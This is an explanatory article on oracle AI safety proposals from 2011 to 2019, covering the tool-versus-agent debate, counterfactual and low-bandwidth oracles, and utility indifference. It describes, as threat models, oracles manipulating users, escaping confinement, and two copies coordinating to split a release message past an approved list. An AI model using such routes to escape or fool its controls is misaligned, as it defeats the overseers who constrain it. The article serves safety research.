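# What the oracle AI designs of the late 2010s conceded to earlier critics

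## What an oracle AI is and how the debate about it ran from 2011 to 2019

An oracle AI is an AI system whose only intended effect on the world is its answers to questions. People who worry about very capable AI have proposed such systems many times, since a machine that only answers questions seems easier to control than one that moves money or runs a factory. According to *Oracle AI*, a reference entry on LessWrong, the web forum where much of this debate took place, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the name. Between 2011 and 2014, critics including Bostrom argued that an oracle far more intelligent than people would still be dangerous. Between 2017 and 2019, a few researchers published new designs with that criticism in mind and accepted some of it outright.

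### Oracle, tool, agent and box

A route planner illustrates the main terms. Google Maps compares possible routes, scores them by things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. If someone connected the same software to the steering and pedals, it would make the same calculation, but the car would drive the best-scoring route without anyone first deciding whether to take it.

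Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, used the example of Google Maps to define "tool" and "agent". Both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given existing data. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the best action, its probable results and other actions that score well, whereas an agent executes the best action. Most of the literature uses "agent" a little more broadly, for any system that selects its outputs by their expected effect on some goal or reward, including one that outputs only sentences.

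So an oracle can be an agent. A route planner that earns a point whenever its predicted arrival time is right does not control the car. But it would score best by recommending empty roads, where arrival times are easy to predict, even when a faster road is open. It would then be choosing its answers for their effect on what drivers do. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's book, lists both possibilities: an oracle might be a non-agent tool, or a rational agent that can act only through its answers. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute in 2012, made the same distinction in a taxonomy that the LessWrong entry summarises. He classed oracles without goals as calculators and would not call them "AI".

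The box is the physical, digital and procedural confinement that should leave an AI no channel to the world except its answers. An AI can be an oracle without being boxed, like a question-answering program on an ordinary networked computer, or boxed without being an oracle, like a robot in a sealed laboratory. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in another online reference work, points out that people often assume oracles are boxed and sometimes treat the study of the two as one subject.

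Two more terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that builds systems to collect as much reward as possible. Reward is a number that the designers arrange for the system to receive when it does well. An episode is one round of question, answer and reward, such as a single trip for the route planner. When the reward is episodic, the designers intend the system to pursue reward only in the current round, so that it has no reason to give a slightly odd answer today to gain a better position next month.

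Capability control makes an AI safe by limiting what it can do or say, while motivational control (Bostrom calls it "motivation selection") does so by shaping what it aims at. In the self-driving car, a speed limiter is capability control, and a scoring formula that gives weight to pedestrian safety is motivational control. An oracle can involve both, though it looks like pure capability control and people often discuss it that way. Choosing an episodic reward already means deciding what the system aims at, and Grace lists both kinds of control among the ways to constrain an oracle.

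### The first round, 2011 to 2014

Holden Karnofsky came to the subject as co-executive director of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. People kept asking GiveWell about the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that worked on "Friendly AI", meaning AI whose goals are reasonably in line with what people want. On 10 May 2011 Karnofsky phoned Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute, and they continued the discussion by email into late June.

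The transcript of Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) contains most of the later debate in rough form. Karnofsky asked why a computer that could calculate the results of different actions should not simply report them. Tallinn answered that the calculating might itself do damage, since a powerful system could commandeer physical resources in order to compute. Karnofsky replied that people who understood prediction well enough could program that understanding into a computer, which would then report the likely consequences of different actions without rewriting its own code or deciding to acquire more hardware. Tallinn said he had not considered this case. A day later he objected that such a system would be unstable, because anyone could attach a trivial "master" program that queries it repeatedly and carries out whatever it returns. Karnofsky then sketched a two-line program that predicts the outcome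 of a hypothetical action from the data and prints the prediction. He thought it unlikely that anyone sensible would attach a master to it, just as he did not think any reasonable person would be tempted to connect Google Maps to their car and let it drive.

Karnofsky agreed with Tallinn that the reporting program would be enormously dangerous, because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. They disagreed about probability. Tallinn restated Karnofsky's view as three claims, that the first general AI will be a planner of this sort, that it will have no side effects, and that nobody will use it to make another kind of AI. Karnofsky said this was not exactly his position but might be close enough. Tallinn put the chance that all three claims were true below 10%, and probably below 1% once he weighed the other evidence. Two of the three are forecasts about what engineers will do,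 which inspecting a program could not settle.

Karnofsky set out the tool proposal in full on 11 May 2012. His central claim was that nearly all existing software calculates and acts in separable steps, so a programmer can replace "execute" with "display". IBM's Watson, which had played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as an agent, could instead list its top candidate answers with a score for each. He expected general AI to work this way by default. Such a tool would have no overall aim, so it would have no reason to mislead anyone about its results, although it might misread a question and rank the wrong option first. People could also use it to study the safety of agents and to test a proposed goal by experiment before giving it to an agent.

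Karnofsky distinguished his tool AI from two kinds of oracle because it had no motivation that people would need to restrain or perfect. Some writers had described the first kind, a hostile AI that people hold by force. He and Tallinn had discussed the second, an AI with a carefully designed goal of answering helpfully. Karnofsky thought this kind might be as hard to build as a Friendly AI.

Karnofsky also answered three objections to his argument. The first was that advanced AI will come from programs that rewrite themselves, and will therefore be an agent. He answered that a self-improvement process could stop after a set number of rounds and produce a new tool. The second was that a tool would have to go out and gather data. Karnofsky's definition treats the data set D as fixed, and where more data would help, the tool can print a proposal for collecting it. The third was that people racing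 for power will build agents anyway. Karnofsky said that such people would not pause to use the institute's safety theory either, and that the remedy was security against reckless launches. This is a fair point against funding the institute, but it doesn't show that people will stick to tools.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, had argued in an earlier essay, *Dreams of Friendliness*, that a question-answerer needs at least the goal of answering questions, and that this goal leads to others, such as acquiring information and improving its own code. Karnofsky found the argument vague and thought it ignored ordinary software. Yudkowsky (2012) replied on 12 June in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He accepted that a planner that does not modify itself might turn out to be the right design, but denied that it was an obvious choice or that it would let its builders avoid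 the hard problems. He said the proposal still left four parts unexplained: how the system understands what the user wants, predicts consequences, finds a good plan without checking every possible plan, and explains the plan to a person. He also disputed Karnofsky's account of how software has worked, pointing out that computers reallocate memory without asking, factory robots do not offer suggestions, and trading programs execute their own orders within microseconds. These examples weaken Karnofsky's claim that software *usually* runs as a tool more than his claim that it *can*.

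The disagreement depends on what "display" means. If fixed code draws the result on a map, then Karnofsky is right that nothing in the program would lead it to deceive. But a plan for curing a disease may be far too complicated for fixed code to present. The system would then have to choose among many possible explanations. If it chooses by predicting how each will change the user's beliefs, the display step becomes a search for the output with the best effect on a person, which makes the system an agent again under the broader definition.

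Academic work on oracles appeared in the same weeks. On 1 June, the journal *Minds and Machines* published *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, all at Oxford. Karnofsky had already cited the paper in May, and complained that it took an oracle to be an agent in a box. The paper reviewed methods for controlling an oracle: physical confinement, rules for the people who talk to it, ways of checking its accuracy, and attempts to give it the goal of answering and nothing more. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom called the survey "a generally discouraging exercise", but judged that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI, while remaining potentially dangerous. These judgments are consistent, since an oracle can be safer than the alternative without being safe. Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for oracle AI*, put both more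 bluntly, calling oracles "not particularly safe" but "strictly safer" than general AIs.

In Grace's summary, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes four "castes" of advanced AI. An oracle answers questions; a genie carries out one high-level command and then waits for the next; a sovereign acts on its own in pursuit of possibly long-range objectives; and the fourth caste is Karnofsky's tool. Each could more or less do the work of the others, so they differ less in what they can ultimately achieve than in how people try to control them. Bostrom thought an oracle looked safer than a genie, but he warned that the ranking of all the castes is less obvious than it seems. An oracle that works exactly as intended still gives its power to whoever asks the questions. A participant in *Superintelligence 16*, the reading group's next session, understood Bostrom to argue that a strong enough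 search process more or less amounts to a goal, so tools would share the problems of agents.

By then the critics had four main objections on the table:

1. An oracle can manipulate people through its answers, and so change the world without any other means of acting on it.
2. A confined AI can get out of its box, by finding a flaw in the confinement or by persuading someone to open it.
3. Oracles turn into agents, either because answering hard questions takes goal-directed search or because people connect the answers to something that acts.
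4. Safety has to come from the AI's goals, since no set of restrictions will hold a system much more intelligent than the people who impose them.

### The second round, 2017 to 2019

Armstrong published the first of the new designs in 2017 and revised the paper in 2018 with Xavier O'Rourke of the Australian National University. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes two systems: the counterfactual oracle, which earns reward only in the rare episodes when no person reads its answer, and the low-bandwidth oracle, which may choose only from a short list of answers that people think are safe. In 2019 Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter added the boxed myopic agent, which seeks reward only within one episode while it and its human operator are in a sealed room.

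The rest of the discussion in 2019 took place on LessWrong. Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle, which moved the conversation from whether anyone should build one to what it could be used for. Steven Byrnes defended research on oracle and tool AI. Wei Dai argued that counterfactual oracles amount to online supervised learning, a familiar kind of machine learning, with the training episodes chosen at random. Abram Demski wrote "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", about a prediction machine.

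Armstrong was on both sides of this debate. He was first author of the discouraging 2012 survey, and he posted "Tools want to become agents" on 4 July 2014, according to the dates in LessWrong's *Tool AI*. Three years later he was designing oracles. Critics and designers were therefore not separate camps, and "conceded" here means only that a designer started from a premise that a critic had used against oracles.

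In the opening of the paper with O'Rourke, for example, the two authors say that nobody knows how powerful AI will become or how easily its answers could manipulate people. They then deliberately assume the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible outputs would eventually lead to its release, and release earns it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle in that position picks the output that frees it. They chose this starting point because a design that is safe in the hardest case should also be safe in easier ones. They could adopt the critics' premise for this purpose without believing that real oracles will be nearly that dangerous.

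### Four possible findings on each premise

An objection usually rests on several premises, and a designer may accept one and dispute another. Each premise has four possible findings.

A premise counts as *accepted* when the designers state it as true or build it into their model, as Armstrong and O'Rourke did with the premise that an oracle escapes whenever it would benefit from escaping.

A premise counts as *defeated by a mechanism* when a working part of the design makes it false and the designers can explain how. For example, the low-bandwidth oracle's short list is meant to ensure that the oracle has no dangerous answer available. Such mechanisms depend on conditions (someone has to get the list right), which must be stated with the finding.

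A premise is *assumed away* when the designers simply suppose it is false. Armstrong and O'Rourke treat the box this way. They assume the confinement is perfect, so that the AI can affect the world only through its answers, and then address the problems that remain. A paper may fairly take one problem at a time, but readers learn nothing from this assumption about whether a superintelligent system could break out through the hardware.

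The last finding, *not addressed*, applies to a premise that the designers neither grant nor deny. Tallinn's "master" program is an example. Armstrong and O'Rourke worked out what a safe oracle would answer, but did not address what happens when its owner connects it to a machine that carries out its answers.

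## The counterfactual oracle, which is rewarded only for answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume a worst case in which at least one output, e, frees the oracle and earns it the highest reward. An ordinary oracle always picks e, which could be blackmail, a bribe, a show of goodwill, or a plausible answer whose side effects free the oracle much later.

Switching the oracle off as soon as it has answered, before anyone reads the answer, would remove the attraction of e, because the oracle's reward would be final before its answer could have any effect. But a true answer would then get no more reward than a false one, so the oracle would be safe but useless. The counterfactual oracle keeps the early shutdown and adds a way to reward accuracy.

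### How an episode runs

Suppose a user wants to know what a company's shares will cost in three months. Call the true price F and the oracle's answer o. An episode goes as follows:

1. The user submits the question and the oracle produces o.
2. A random device determines whether the erasure event E occurs. The designers give E a small probability.
3. If E does not occur, the oracle receives a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only after that do people read o.
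4. If E occurs, nobody ever reads o. An automated judge stores it, waits three months, looks up the price in a source that the designers chose beforehand, and pays a reward that depends on how close o came. The episode then ends.

Users get to read nearly every answer, but the oracle gets no reward for the ones they read. The model still includes the critics' premise that an oracle will escape whenever escaping increases its reward. The design prevents escape from increasing the reward, because by the time anyone could let the oracle out, it has already received a reward of zero.

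The design's safety depends on two conditions. The oracle must be unable to manipulate the judge, which Armstrong and O'Rourke assume, and each episode must stand alone. A commenter in *Oracle paper*, an online discussion of the design, described how an oracle that planned across many questions could give the same escape message every time, accept bad scores in the episodes where its answer was erased unread, and wait for the first episode in which somebody read it. An episodic reward rules this out because the oracle's reward in one episode doesn't depend on later ones.

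### Deriving the best answer

A proper scoring rule is a reward formula whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports its true expectation. A common one is the negative squared error, S(F, o) = −(F − o)². An answer that misses by 2 scores −4, and one that misses by 10 scores −100. Let I_E equal 1 when the erasure event occurs and 0 when it does not. The oracle's reward is then

R = I_E · S(F, o) = −I_E · (F − o)²

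Write p for the probability of E, and 𝔼 for an expected value, with a vertical bar for "given". The expected reward for answering o is

𝔼[R] = p · 𝔼[−(F − o)² | E, o] + (1 − p) · 0

The second term is zero for every answer, including e, so only the erased episodes affect the choice. Within those episodes, let μ be the mean of F and V its variance, which measures how widely F scatters around the mean. The expected squared error of any fixed guess is the variance plus the squared distance between the guess and the mean, so

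𝔼[R] = −p · (V + (μ − o)²)

The argument turns on the fact that neither μ nor V depends on o. Investors and customers cannot react to a number that nobody has seen. In symbols, 𝔼[F | E, o] = 𝔼[F | E] for every possible o. All the oracle can do is shrink the term (μ − o)², which reaches zero when

o = μ = 𝔼[F | E]

So the best answer is the value the oracle expects F to have if nobody reads the answer. Suppose that in this case the price will be either 4 or 8, with equal chances. The mean is 6 and the variance is 4. Answering 6 scores −4 on average, and answering 8 scores −8. A smaller p brings both expected rewards closer to zero in the same proportion, so 6 is still the better answer.

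An ordinary oracle, which is scored on answers that people read, has two more ways to do well. It can move μ towards its answer by influencing the readers, or it can lower V by making the outcome more predictable. A forecast that a company will soon be worthless can do both, because if enough people believe it, the company fails and the price settles at zero. An oracle cannot do either with an answer that nobody reads.

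### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on an invented market of 26 companies. If nobody sees the prediction for company number i, its profit is 26 − i, so the first company earns 25 and the last earns nothing. If people do see the prediction, it partly confirms itself, and the profit becomes

0.7 × unseen profit + 0.6 × prediction

The oracle in this experiment is a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. It takes a list of 26 numbers, with a 1 in the position of the company in question and zeros elsewhere, and outputs a predicted profit. The network learns only from erased episodes.

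Take the company with an unseen profit of 6. A fully trained oracle predicts 6. When people read this, the profit rises to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, and the prediction turns out to be too low. A prediction x that came true after publication would have to satisfy x = 4.2 + 0.6x, which gives 10.5. A network trained on published outcomes would drift towards 10.5, and its record would look perfect. The same arithmetic gives these values for other companies:

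| Unseen profit | Trained oracle's prediction | Profit after publication | Self-confirming prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| 15 | 15 | 19.5 | 26.25 |
| 25 | 25 | 32.5 | 43.75 |

In the experiment, the mean squared error in erased episodes fell to zero, while the error in read episodes did not. The formulas show where the second error should settle. If the unseen profit is u, a perfect counterfactual prediction is u and the published profit is 1.3u, so the oracle misses by 0.3u and the squared error is 0.09u². The average of u² over the values 0 to 25 is 212.5. The mean squared error in read episodes should therefore approach 0.09 × 212.5, or about 19.1, if every company comes up equally often. (This is arithmetic from the formulas, not a result that Armstrong and O'Rourke state.)

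The experiment confirms the algebra but tests little else. The network cannot plan or persuade, no output in this market corresponds to e, and a lookup table with 26 entries would work as well. The experiment does show the design's drawback clearly. Users read a forecast for a world in which they did not read it, and in this market the real profits are 30% higher than forecast.

How much this matters depends on the question. Publishing a forecast of next week's weather does not change the weather, so the two kinds of forecast agree. For a warning, the counterfactual forecast may even be the one people want. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, notes that someone who asks an oracle about future risks hopes the predictions will prove false once people have heard them. A forecast of the damage if nobody hears the warning can help people prevent that damage.

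### What users can ask

The judge has to score an answer without help from anyone who has read it, so F must be something people can specify fully and measure. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if, after an erasure, somebody tests the treatment and the judge receives the result. Without that test, the oracle has no incentive to get the question right, and the answers people read will be no better than the ones the judge could not score.

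The design does not limit the length of an answer. One erasure event can cover many questions, and the reward is the sum of their scores. When no erasure occurs, the oracle shuts down at once, and the user can immediately start another with new questions.

A user can also ask which value some quantity is most likely to take, and how likely that value is. The oracle gives a value x and a probability o. The negative squared error would be a bad reward here, because the oracle could score perfectly by naming a value that will never occur and giving it a probability of zero. If q is the true probability of x, and the outcome counts as 1 if x occurs and 0 otherwise, an honest o = q scores −q(1 − q) on average, which is a perfect 0 when x is impossible.

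Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid this with a different member of the family of proper scoring rules:

S_g(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) · g′(o)

Here g is a convex function that increases with o, and g′ is its slope. An honest answer now scores g(q) on average, and since g increases, the most probable value scores highest. If g(o) = o², for example, a value with probability 0.6 scores 0.36 on average, and one with probability 0.3 scores 0.09.

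After an erasure, the user has no answer and will be tempted to put the same question to a second oracle, which Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid. Let E₁ and E₂ be the erasure events of the two oracles. The user wants 𝔼[F | E₁, E₂], the expected outcome if neither answer has any influence. But if people respond to E₁ by consulting the second oracle, they will usually read its answer and act on it. The first oracle's best answer is still 𝔼[F | E₁], which then includes the effects of the second oracle's answer.

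The company with an unseen profit of 6 illustrates the damage. Suppose the second oracle publishes a prediction of 6 whenever someone hides the first oracle's answer. The profit is then 7.8, and the first oracle learns to predict 7.8. If the second oracle then learns from episodes in which people have read that 7.8, its prediction rises to 4.2 + 0.6 × 7.8 = 8.88. Further rounds move both predictions towards 10.5, the self-confirming value that the design is meant to prevent. Armstrong's *Contest*, the 2019 post that offered $1,000 for good questions, kept a version of the rule by letting entrants run an oracle only once per episode and requiring anyone who wanted several oracles on one problem to justify it.

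### Utility indifference, a related idea from 2010

The counterfactual oracle's reward depends on a random event. Seven years earlier, in a short technical report, Armstrong had used a random event to remove an AI's motive for interfering with its controls.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined an AI with explosives attached to it and a person in another room holding the detonator. This does little to restrain a very intelligent AI, which would first disable the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong wanted an AI that would gain nothing by doing so. In his method, the designers choose a random event X, such as a quantum measurement, and wire the explosives so that they almost certainly go off if X = 1. The designers then adjust the AI's utility function, the formula that ranks possible outcomes, so that the AI is indifferent to how X turns out.

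The adjustment works on every possible history h up to the moment of X. Let U₁(h) be the average utility of the worlds that share this history and in which X = 1, and let U₀(h) be the average for those in which X = 0. The new utility function v is

- v = u, if X = 0
- v = u − U₁(h) + U₀(h), if X = 1

The average of v over the worlds with X = 1 is U₁(h) − U₁(h) + U₀(h), which equals U₀(h). The average over the worlds with X = 0 is also U₀(h), so the AI's expected utility is U₀(h) whatever the probability of X = 1. If the AI assigns a utility of 100 to survival and 0 to destruction, the adjustment adds 100 in the worlds where the explosives go off. Cutting the detonator wire would change only U₁(h), which cancels out, so the AI has no reason to put effort into cutting it.

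An AI with this utility function plans as if X = 0 were certain. The counterfactual oracle likewise answers as if erasure were certain, but its design is simpler. The designers write the reward themselves and set it to zero when the answer is not erased, so they need no compensation term and no access to a utility function that they may not understand.

The simpler method also achieves less, because the oracle is not indifferent to whether E happens, even though its answer does not depend on the probability of E. Under the squared-error score, the reward is at most 0 and usually negative when the episode is erased, and always 0 when it is read. If some output could make erasure less likely, the oracle would have a reason to produce it. The random device must therefore be beyond the oracle's influence.

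In 2010, Armstrong had recommended a quantum measurement partly to keep the probability of X constant and partly to avoid a division by zero, which could occur if the AI discovered that one result was impossible. He admitted other difficulties with utility indifference. People probably could not sort all possible worlds by their histories, and leaving that work to the AI would be dangerous. An AI that rewrote itself would probably keep the indifference, but Armstrong could not guarantee it.

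### The same design as machine learning

The oracle described so far is an ideal reasoner that knows its reward formula and works out the best answer. In practice, engineers would more likely train a network, using an algorithm that adjusts it after each example to reduce its error. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Wei Dai, 2019) translated the design into these terms. An erasure event means that the current episode becomes a training episode. An automated system compares the hidden answer with the true outcome, which machine-learning researchers call the label, and the algorithm updates the network. In the remaining episodes, people read the answer and the algorithm skips the update. The 26-company network learned this way.

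Wei Dai's title lists most of what the translation requires. The training is supervised, meaning that the network learns from correct labels. It is also online, meaning that learning continues while people use the system, so the oracle can adapt when the world changes. The training episodes are selected at random. Wei Dai adds that the oracle's answer must not influence the label. Whoever produces the label may look at the question, but the answer has to stay in a protected system until the error is computed.

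In the derivation, skipping the update is equivalent to giving a reward of 0, but in practice they can differ slightly. Some reinforcement-learning algorithms compare each reward with a recent average. Since no erased episode scores above 0, such an algorithm would treat the 0 from nearly every read episode as better than average and reinforce whatever answer the oracle had just given. These adjustments cancel out on average, because every answer in a read episode earns the same 0, but they make learning noisier, which skipping the update avoids.

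Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, had described a closely related method called "counterfactual oversight". His *Human in the counterfactual loop* concerns machines that act, such as one that trades assets or operates heavy equipment. Whenever the machine needs a human judgment, it flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a probability of, say, 0.001%. Either way, it predicts what a person would say if the coin came up heads, and uses that prediction in its decision. On heads, it also consults the person, whose verdict may arrive long after the decision. A machine that made a million such decisions would consult somebody about ten times. Like the counterfactual oracle, the machine predicts what happens in a rare event, but here the event is that a person is consulted, rather than that an erasure stops people from reading the answer.

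In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano presents the method as a stricter version of what engineers already do. They usually train a system on labelled examples and then deploy it. Problems appear if the world changes afterwards, or if the system has learned a coincidence that held only in the training examples. Christiano proposes to keep labelling a small random sample of the cases the system handles after deployment, and to choose them only after it has made its decision. If the system cannot predict which cases will be chosen, it cannot behave well on those and differently on the rest. He thinks this is more than most applications need, but useful for checking whether supervised learning could still work with extremely capable systems.

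This guarantee covers which answers an oracle gives, not how accurate they are. The 26-company network gives the same answers in both kinds of episode. The answers are exact when nobody reads them but wrong by as much as 7.5 when people do, because publishing them changes the companies' profits.

In the derivation, the best answer is the same for any probability of erasure above zero, but the probability matters in training because the network can learn that answer only from erased episodes. If designers erase one answer in 100, they need about 50,000 questions to collect 500 training episodes, and if they erase one in 1,000, they need about 500,000. Slow questions add to the delay, since the network can't learn from a three-month forecast until the three months are over. A higher probability of erasure speeds up learning but leaves users with fewer answers.

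Christiano discusses the same drawback in his machines. He would keep the probability above zero because overseers need practice and the predictor needs data. He expects a sophisticated system to need less data, because it can learn from other things people say and do. For example, if someone asks a worker to be careful with a stack of boxes, the system could infer that they would object to a plan that drops them. Many similar machines could also share their examples. A weak system, however, may have to consult people regularly. Wei Dai warns that an oracle built with current methods might perform very badly, and possibly do harm, while it adjusts to a change in the world. Rare erasures would prolong that period.

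Wei Dai disagreed with Armstrong and O'Rourke's description of the design as "safe and useful" because several problems remained, including whether training would produce a system with the intended goal. A comment under the post extends the second-oracle problem to competitors. Several firms might each build a counterfactual oracle for the stock market, each with its own random device. When one firm hides an answer, the others' answers are still public, so the oracles learn from outcomes that other oracles have influenced, even though no single firm has broken the rule against asking twice.

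Christiano also asked Armstrong whether the design needed a reward function. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, answered that a simple sequence predictor would do without one. The predictor continues a series of observations in which a special symbol appears just before each answer that nobody reads. To answer a new question, it forecasts the next observation as though that symbol had just appeared. It still needs some real erasures in its history, or it would have no examples of what follows the symbol.

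### Causal diagrams and imaginary erasures

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) uses diagrams to compare the counterfactual oracle with other proposals for safe AI. In the diagrams, squares stand for a system's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and arrows for causal influence. If arrows lead from the system's answer to the state of the world, and from there to its reward, the system has both the ability and the incentive to influence the world.

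Their diagram of ordinary supervised learning has no arrow from the answer to the state of the world, because the labels don't depend on the answer. They add that arrow for a stock-price forecaster whose customers trade on its predictions, since its influence on prices gives it an incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies. Their diagram of the counterfactual oracle contains two copies of the world. In the actual copy, people read the answer and it affects what happens. In the other, nobody reads the answer, and the reward depends only on this copy. Because no path leads from the answer through the actual world to the reward, the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world.

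The diagram makes the argument easy to check, but nobody can observe both copies of the world for the same question, so in practice some answers are chosen at random and erased before anyone reads them. An answer that is read affects the world, but the reward depends on the world only in episodes where the answer is erased and so does not affect it. The conclusion also holds only if the diagram leaves out no real arrow, such as one from the answer to the judge's records. And it requires a trained system to act as if it were maximising its training reward, which Everitt and colleagues assume in order to predict behaviour.

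Holtman, an independent researcher in Eindhoven, moved the erasures out of the real world. His oracle can only display text on a screen. It learns a model of the world from real observations and chooses its answer using an altered version of that model, the "planning world", in which the screen stays blank whatever the oracle chooses. The oracle finds the answer that best predicts what happens in the planning world and displays it on the real screen, so users never lose an answer and nobody needs a random device.

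The model must predict how people behave when they see a blank screen, although no real user ever sees one. Holtman points out that Armstrong and O'Rourke's random erasures solve this problem, and compares them to exploration in reinforcement learning, where a system occasionally tries something unusual to learn from the result. As a substitute, he suggests learning from earlier occasions when people read answers to other questions. An answer about rainfall gives them as little information about next month's share price as a blank screen would, so the model could use those occasions to estimate what people do without a forecast of the price. No answers have to be erased this way, but an automated judge can no longer check the oracle's forecast against what happens after a real erasure. The second-oracle problem also remains. If the people in the planning world respond to a blank screen by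 consulting another oracle, that oracle will influence the answer on the real screen.

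## Designs that limit the answers or the time horizon

The low-bandwidth oracle is rewarded for answers that people read, so it does not need the counterfactual oracle's random erasures. Armstrong and O'Rourke keep their worst-case assumption but make the escape output e unavailable by letting the oracle choose only from a list L of answers that people have approved beforehand.

### The approved list

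In the most extreme version, the oracle gets a single question and can answer only "yes" or "no". Armstrong and O'Rourke think it highly unlikely that either word would lead to the oracle's release. To allow richer answers, they suggest estimating K, the length of the shortest message that could do harm, and approving only messages shorter than K.

Bandwidth here means the amount of information in the oracle's choice. Choosing between two answers conveys one bit, choosing among 32 conveys five, and each further bit doubles the number of possible answers. The length of the answers doesn't affect the bandwidth. If people write two 300-page reports and let the oracle pick one, it conveys one bit, because it wrote none of the text.

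People have to judge every entry correctly, and Armstrong and O'Rourke give no method for estimating K. Even one mistake is dangerous under their worst-case assumption that the oracle looks for whichever entry frees it. If the designers judge 999 entries out of 1,000 correctly, the oracle would choose the one they misjudged.

Long lists make this harder. *Contest* describes a low-bandwidth oracle that helps a funder choose among a million AI safety projects. That choice conveys only about 20 bits, but nobody could work out the consequences of funding each project. A commenter on *Contest* described how an oracle might exploit a list of harmless-looking actions. Suppose one of the actions would stop a hostile AI that is about to appear. If that AI would later set the oracle's reward to the maximum, the oracle would recommend a different action.

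### Scoring an answer that people have read

The list tells the oracle what it may say, and the reward function tells it what the question is. For example, L might be a list of companies, with the implicit question of whose shares will do best over the next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest the reward

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

Here |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is evidently the rank of the chosen company, with 1 for the best performer. With five companies, the oracle earns (5 − 1)/4 = 1 for naming the best, 0.5 for the third and 0 for the worst. People read the answer, invest, watch the market for a week and give the oracle its reward, and then the episode ends.

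Some answers are hard to score even after people act on them. If a funder supports the research project that an oracle picks from a list, the funder can't tell how well another project would have done. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose that the funder also support a second project, chosen at random from the list, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The funder's judgment of "better" can be entirely subjective. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that a sufficiently intelligent oracle could work out what people want without being told the reward function, so people could use it for goals they would recognise only on seeing the result.

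Letting people decide the reward is more flexible than using the counterfactual oracle's automated judge, but these people have read the answer and experienced its effects. The oracle earns the most reward by naming the project they will rate highest in a year, which may not be the most useful one.

### Questions whose best answer survives publication

People always read the answer, so it can change the outcome it describes. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions where this doesn't happen, such as which of ten cities will be warmest tomorrow. They also accept a wider class of "top answer preserving" questions, where the answer may affect the outcome as long as it does not change which answer is best.

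For the formal definition, L must include a blank answer, ∅, which stands for the oracle producing no output. A reward R is top answer preserving if and only if

argmax 𝔼[R(o′) | o = ∅] = argmax 𝔼[R(o′)]

where "argmax" picks out the answer o′ in L with the highest expected reward. The left side gives the answer that would have scored best if the oracle had stayed silent. The right side gives the answer that scores best when the oracle says it. If they match, a low-bandwidth oracle gives the same answer as a counterfactual one.

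Three invented companies show how a question can pass or fail. If nobody hears from the oracle, A's shares will rise by 5%, B's by 3% and C's by 1%. When the oracle names a company, this attracts buyers and adds a fixed number of percentage points to the company's return.

| Company named | Return if the oracle is silent | Return, rank and reward with a 1-point boost | Return, rank and reward with a 6-point boost |
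|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 6%, first, 1 | 11%, first, 1 |
| B | 3% | 4%, second, 0.5 | 9%, first, 1 |
| C | 1% | 2%, third, 0 | 7%, first, 1 |

The question passes with the small boost because, although publication changes the returns, A is the best answer whether or not anyone hears it. With the large boost, any company the oracle names will come first, so the question fails. All three answers earn the full reward, which no longer favours the company that would have done best anyway.

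Because real returns are uncertain, the oracle would break the tie unhelpfully, by choosing the company whose price responds most reliably to being named, perhaps a small one whose shares few people trade. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this kind of question the worst to ask, because the oracle partly determines the outcome it is supposed to predict.

The test requires users to already know something about how the public will react. The owner of a small private fund can probably assume a boost close to zero. A famous oracle that publishes its answers to every investor cannot pass the test so easily, and each success would make the next boost larger.

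### Why two safe halves can make an unsafe whole

A short list of possible answers limits what users can learn, so they will be tempted to split a long answer between several oracles. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, people are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so a full answer takes 10 bits (1,024 = 2¹⁰). They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five.

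Each oracle then chooses from a list of 2⁵ = 32 messages that people have approved. But the users read the two halves together, and nobody has checked the 32 × 32 = 1,024 possible pairs. In the paper's notation, the list L may be safe while L × L, the set of all pairs, is not.

Suppose the users number the possible answers from 0 to 1,023. The correct answer is number 300, or 01001 01100 in binary. Number 709, or 10110 00101, is a message that would persuade them to release both oracles. Neither half of 709 means anything by itself. If the first oracle gives 10110 and the second gives 00101, the users release both, and both collect more reward than a correct answer would have earned them.

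The two oracles have to coordinate to do this. If only the first one tries, the combined halves are 10110 01100, or 716, which is wrong and frees neither of them. But two copies of the same program with the same information could each predict what the other will do without communicating.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is for the users to run the first oracle, verify its five-bit half of the message, give it its reward and terminate it before starting the second. The first oracle then gains nothing from contributing to a dangerous message, because its reward is final before the other half exists.

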